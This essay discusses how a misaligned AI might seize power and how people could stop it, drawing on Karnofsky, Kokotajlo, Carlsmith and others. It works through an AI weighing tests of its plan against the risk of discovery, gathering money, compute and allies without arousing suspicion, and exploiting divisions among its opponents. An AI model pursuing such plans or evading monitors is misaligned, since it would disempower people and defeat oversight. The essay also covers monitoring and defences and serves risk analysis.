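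People can take a single lapse as a warning about an AI's other copies only if they can trace it to an AI. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that many business customers use AI under agreements that prohibit keeping records of their conversations. A serious incident might then look like the work of the human customer, and nobody would learn from it. He suggests keeping records securely for a limited time, or offering customers something in return for sharing them.

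Karnofsky's patient AI differs greatly from Sable, the AI that starts a pandemic in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. Karnofsky considers a biological attack one of the worst strategies for an AI that is not yet very powerful. An attack would make people angry and alert without giving the AI control of anything, and they might respond by slowing AI development or trusting AI with less.

### Plans that tolerate mistakes

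An AI needs to know less about others if its plan works whatever they do. Suppose the AI in the earlier example finds a plan C, which succeeds with probability 0.42 whether governments react slowly or fast. It would prefer C to an untested A or B. Testing would still raise its chance of success to 0.5, but would be worthwhile only if the total risk of discovery were below 16%. At a risk of 1% per test, that allows 17 tests instead of 50.

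An AI could tolerate mistakes by collecting things that are useful in almost any situation, such as money, computing power and allies, and deciding what to do next after seeing how others react. It would then need to predict only a short way ahead. It could also leave a generous margin for error.

However, a margin for error works better against nature than against adaptive actors. Building a stronger bridge does not make the river rise, but if an AI gathers far more money and computing power than it seems to need, people may become suspicious and start to resist. States face the same problem when one builds up its army for safety and its neighbours respond by building up theirs. The AI may therefore have to choose between a plan that tolerates mistakes and one that nobody notices.

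The EA Forum critic also doubts that better planning could greatly shorten the development of new weapons. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from first design to large-scale production, and an American aircraft carrier took about ten years to build and fit out. Kokotajlo replied with an analogy to video games, in which the fastest players finish far sooner than good ones, even without exploiting bugs. He guessed that going from roughly human-level AI to swarms of nanobots would take between a day and five years, a range too wide to settle whether others would have time to respond.

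The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in 2022 that better reasoning gives less of an advantage the further ahead one has to plan, because the world is unpredictable. Evidence about human leaders fits this view. Using Swedish military records, Renée Adams and colleagues found that the median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, which is well above average but not exceptional. This suggests that strategy depends on more than reasoning, though it is weak evidence about minds far beyond the human range.

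Barak and Edelman conclude that people could use AIs with short-term goals as tools and keep long-term decisions for themselves. A power-seeking AI would then face human leaders whose AI tools matched its short-term skills.

The obvious reply to Barak and Edelman's argument is that small advantages add up. An AI with a 55% chance of winning each of 100 independent contests will win most of them about 82% of the time, and with 1,000 contests it almost certainly will. It doesn't need to foresee how later contests will go. But if its opponents' tools reduce its chance in each contest to 50%, adding more contests gives it no advantage. So the argument depends less on the limits of prediction than on whether people have AI tools that they can trust and that are as good as the system they face.

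### Exploiting divisions

In his 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo criticised the view that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to conquer it, which he considers simplistic. His counterexamples are Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Each began with a tiny force and won within a few years, with technology that was better than his opponents' but not too advanced for them to fight.

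Kokotajlo attributes much of their success to strategy and diplomacy. By his account, local allies made up 98% of Cortés's army. To see why allies matter so much, suppose two rivals have 50 and 48 units of power and a newcomer has 3. The newcomer would lose badly to either rival alone, but if it joins the weaker one, together they have 51 units against 50. It would still be far weaker than its ally, so it would need some way to turn their shared victory into control.

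In Mexico, the people of Tlaxcala fought the Spaniards, then joined them against their old enemies, the Aztecs. They had their own aims, and Spain later granted them privileges. Pizarro arrived in Peru just after one half-brother had defeated the other in a civil war over the Inca throne. Many historians now describe these wars partly as conflicts among local peoples, in which the Spaniards were one side's allies before they ruled everyone. This can be hard to see in the surviving accounts. Gardiner points out in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish letters and memoirs present the conquest as a just war and treat the local people as childlike. Writers with that purpose had little reason to credit their allies with plans of their own.

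If the allies devised much of the strategy, the conquistadors may have been less cunning than they claimed. This is not reassuring about AI risk, because allies who each made a sensible choice against a familiar enemy could still together bring a stranger to power. An AI might likewise gain power just by offering a government or company help against a rival it already feared.

The main objection to using these cases as precedents is that disease helped the invaders. Smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population during the war. Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Albuquerque, and that even a 90% loss of strength would have left the empires far stronger than the invaders. Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, countered that a state which loses most of its people may also lose its chain of command, so its power could fall by much more than 90%. After reading three long histories,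 Kokotajlo still held his view.

The cases also support the argument from experiment in one respect. Kokotajlo thinks the invaders' main advantage was experience. The Spanish had conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent a century building forts around Africa. Spanish ships had explored the Mexican coast in 1517 and 1518, and Pizarro had made two earlier voyages before the expedition that conquered Peru. An AI might not survive a defeat like the one Cortés suffered in 1520, when the Aztecs drove him out of their capital and killed hundreds of his men. He recovered with Tlaxcala's help and took the city in 1521.

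Japan in the 1850s shows how a warning can help. Western ships and guns were far superior, but Japan's leaders knew that Britain had recently defeated China. Japan modernised within a few decades and kept its independence. The Aztecs and Incas had much less warning. An AI that relied on divisions among its opponents would therefore do best if they had never seen such a takeover attempted, and worse after any failed attempt that became public.

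### A first attempt for both sides

Writers on AI safety often warn that people must get the alignment of a powerful AI right on the "first critical try", because they cannot learn from a mistake that kills everyone. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, uses the phrase for the first moment when AIs could take over if they tried. From then on, people's survival depends on what the AIs choose to do. But he notes that people can still learn from smaller failures, such as a takeover attempt that they catch. People also sometimes succeed at hard things on the first try, as with the Moon landing, by practising first where mistakes do less harm.

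People still disagree about whether practice on weaker systems is good enough. *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes the researcher Sam Marks, who thinks AIs may start trying to deceive people before they can do it well, which would give people a chance to improve their methods.

An AI faces a similar difficulty. It can rehearse parts of a plan in simulation or on copies of other systems, but it cannot rehearse seizing power from real governments. If it fails, people will probably shut it down or retrain it. It also has little data on how people would react, because no AI has openly tried to take over.

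The 0.3 in the earlier example is therefore only an estimate, and the AIs that strike first may be those that overestimate their chances. Suppose many AIs each have a 0.3 chance of winning, but half of them believe it is 0.1 and the other half believe it is 0.5. If an AI strikes only when it believes its chance is above 0.4, every AI that strikes expects to win half the time but wins only 30% of the time. So early attempts may fail more often than the AIs expect, and these failures may warn people.

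AIs still have an advantage in that people have to stop every attempt, while only one needs to succeed. If ten AIs attempt a takeover one after another and each has a 10% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 65%. If people learn enough from each failure to halve the next AI's chance, that probability falls to about 19%. Much of the value of a warning therefore depends on how well people use it.

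### Defenders with AIs of their own

Few of these calculations include other capable AIs, which might detect a takeover attempt or help to stop it. Timothy B. Lee thinks useful knowledge is spread across so many companies and people that firms will each run their own specialised AIs. He expects a competitive economy that is fairly well balanced against any single system, rather than a singleton. A reader replied that a takeover could still happen in such an economy, because a single system could run millions of copies of itself working towards one goal.

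Kraus suggests that cheap language models could continuously review the memories, messages and other output of more powerful systems for signs of malice. Tighter security at AI companies and biology laboratories would also make some plans harder. In the earlier calculation, monitoring raises c, while better security lowers the chance of success even for an AI that skips the test.

Karnofsky also told 80,000 Hours that the side with 90% of the resources has usually won in history, so it might be enough to prevent a takeover if most AIs worked for responsible companies and helped catch the rest. The example of the conquistadors is a reason not to rely on this too heavily, because the opponents of a takeover may have 90% of the resources and still be too divided to use them together.

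Carlsmith asks how defence by AIs might fail. He distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage, based on how many AIs would be needed and whether they would have to cooperate.

| Advantage | When AIs have it | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over alone | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one AI |
| Coordination | Several AIs could take over together, and are able to coordinate | Rely less on AIs for defence, and limit how they communicate |
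| Short-term correlation | Several AIs would disempower people if all sought power at about the same time, even without coordinating | Hard to prevent, since limiting communication is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | The same, over a longer period | Notice and correct each case before the next |

Defence by AIs works best against the first kind. It may fail against the third if one AI's visible bid for power leads others to join in, or if a war gives many AIs an opportunity at once. In those cases, the defenders' AIs could join the attack without having planned it together.

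A world with many AIs might also avoid disaster. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that species and human groups with conflicting goals have often reached stable arrangements, and that there is no reason people and AIs should be different. But people have also wiped out many species without intending to, including the passenger pigeon. An arrangement is more likely to last if each side can still make the other worse off, and people may gradually lose that ability as they hand over more work to AIs.

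The same trend creates a dilemma for defence. Carlsmith thinks that restraining a superintelligent AI will probably require other superintelligent AIs, for example to guard computer systems or supervise work that people cannot follow. But the more people depend on these AIs, the more power AIs collectively hold. He suggests reducing this dependence with AI tools without goals of their own and with technology whose properties people can check for themselves.
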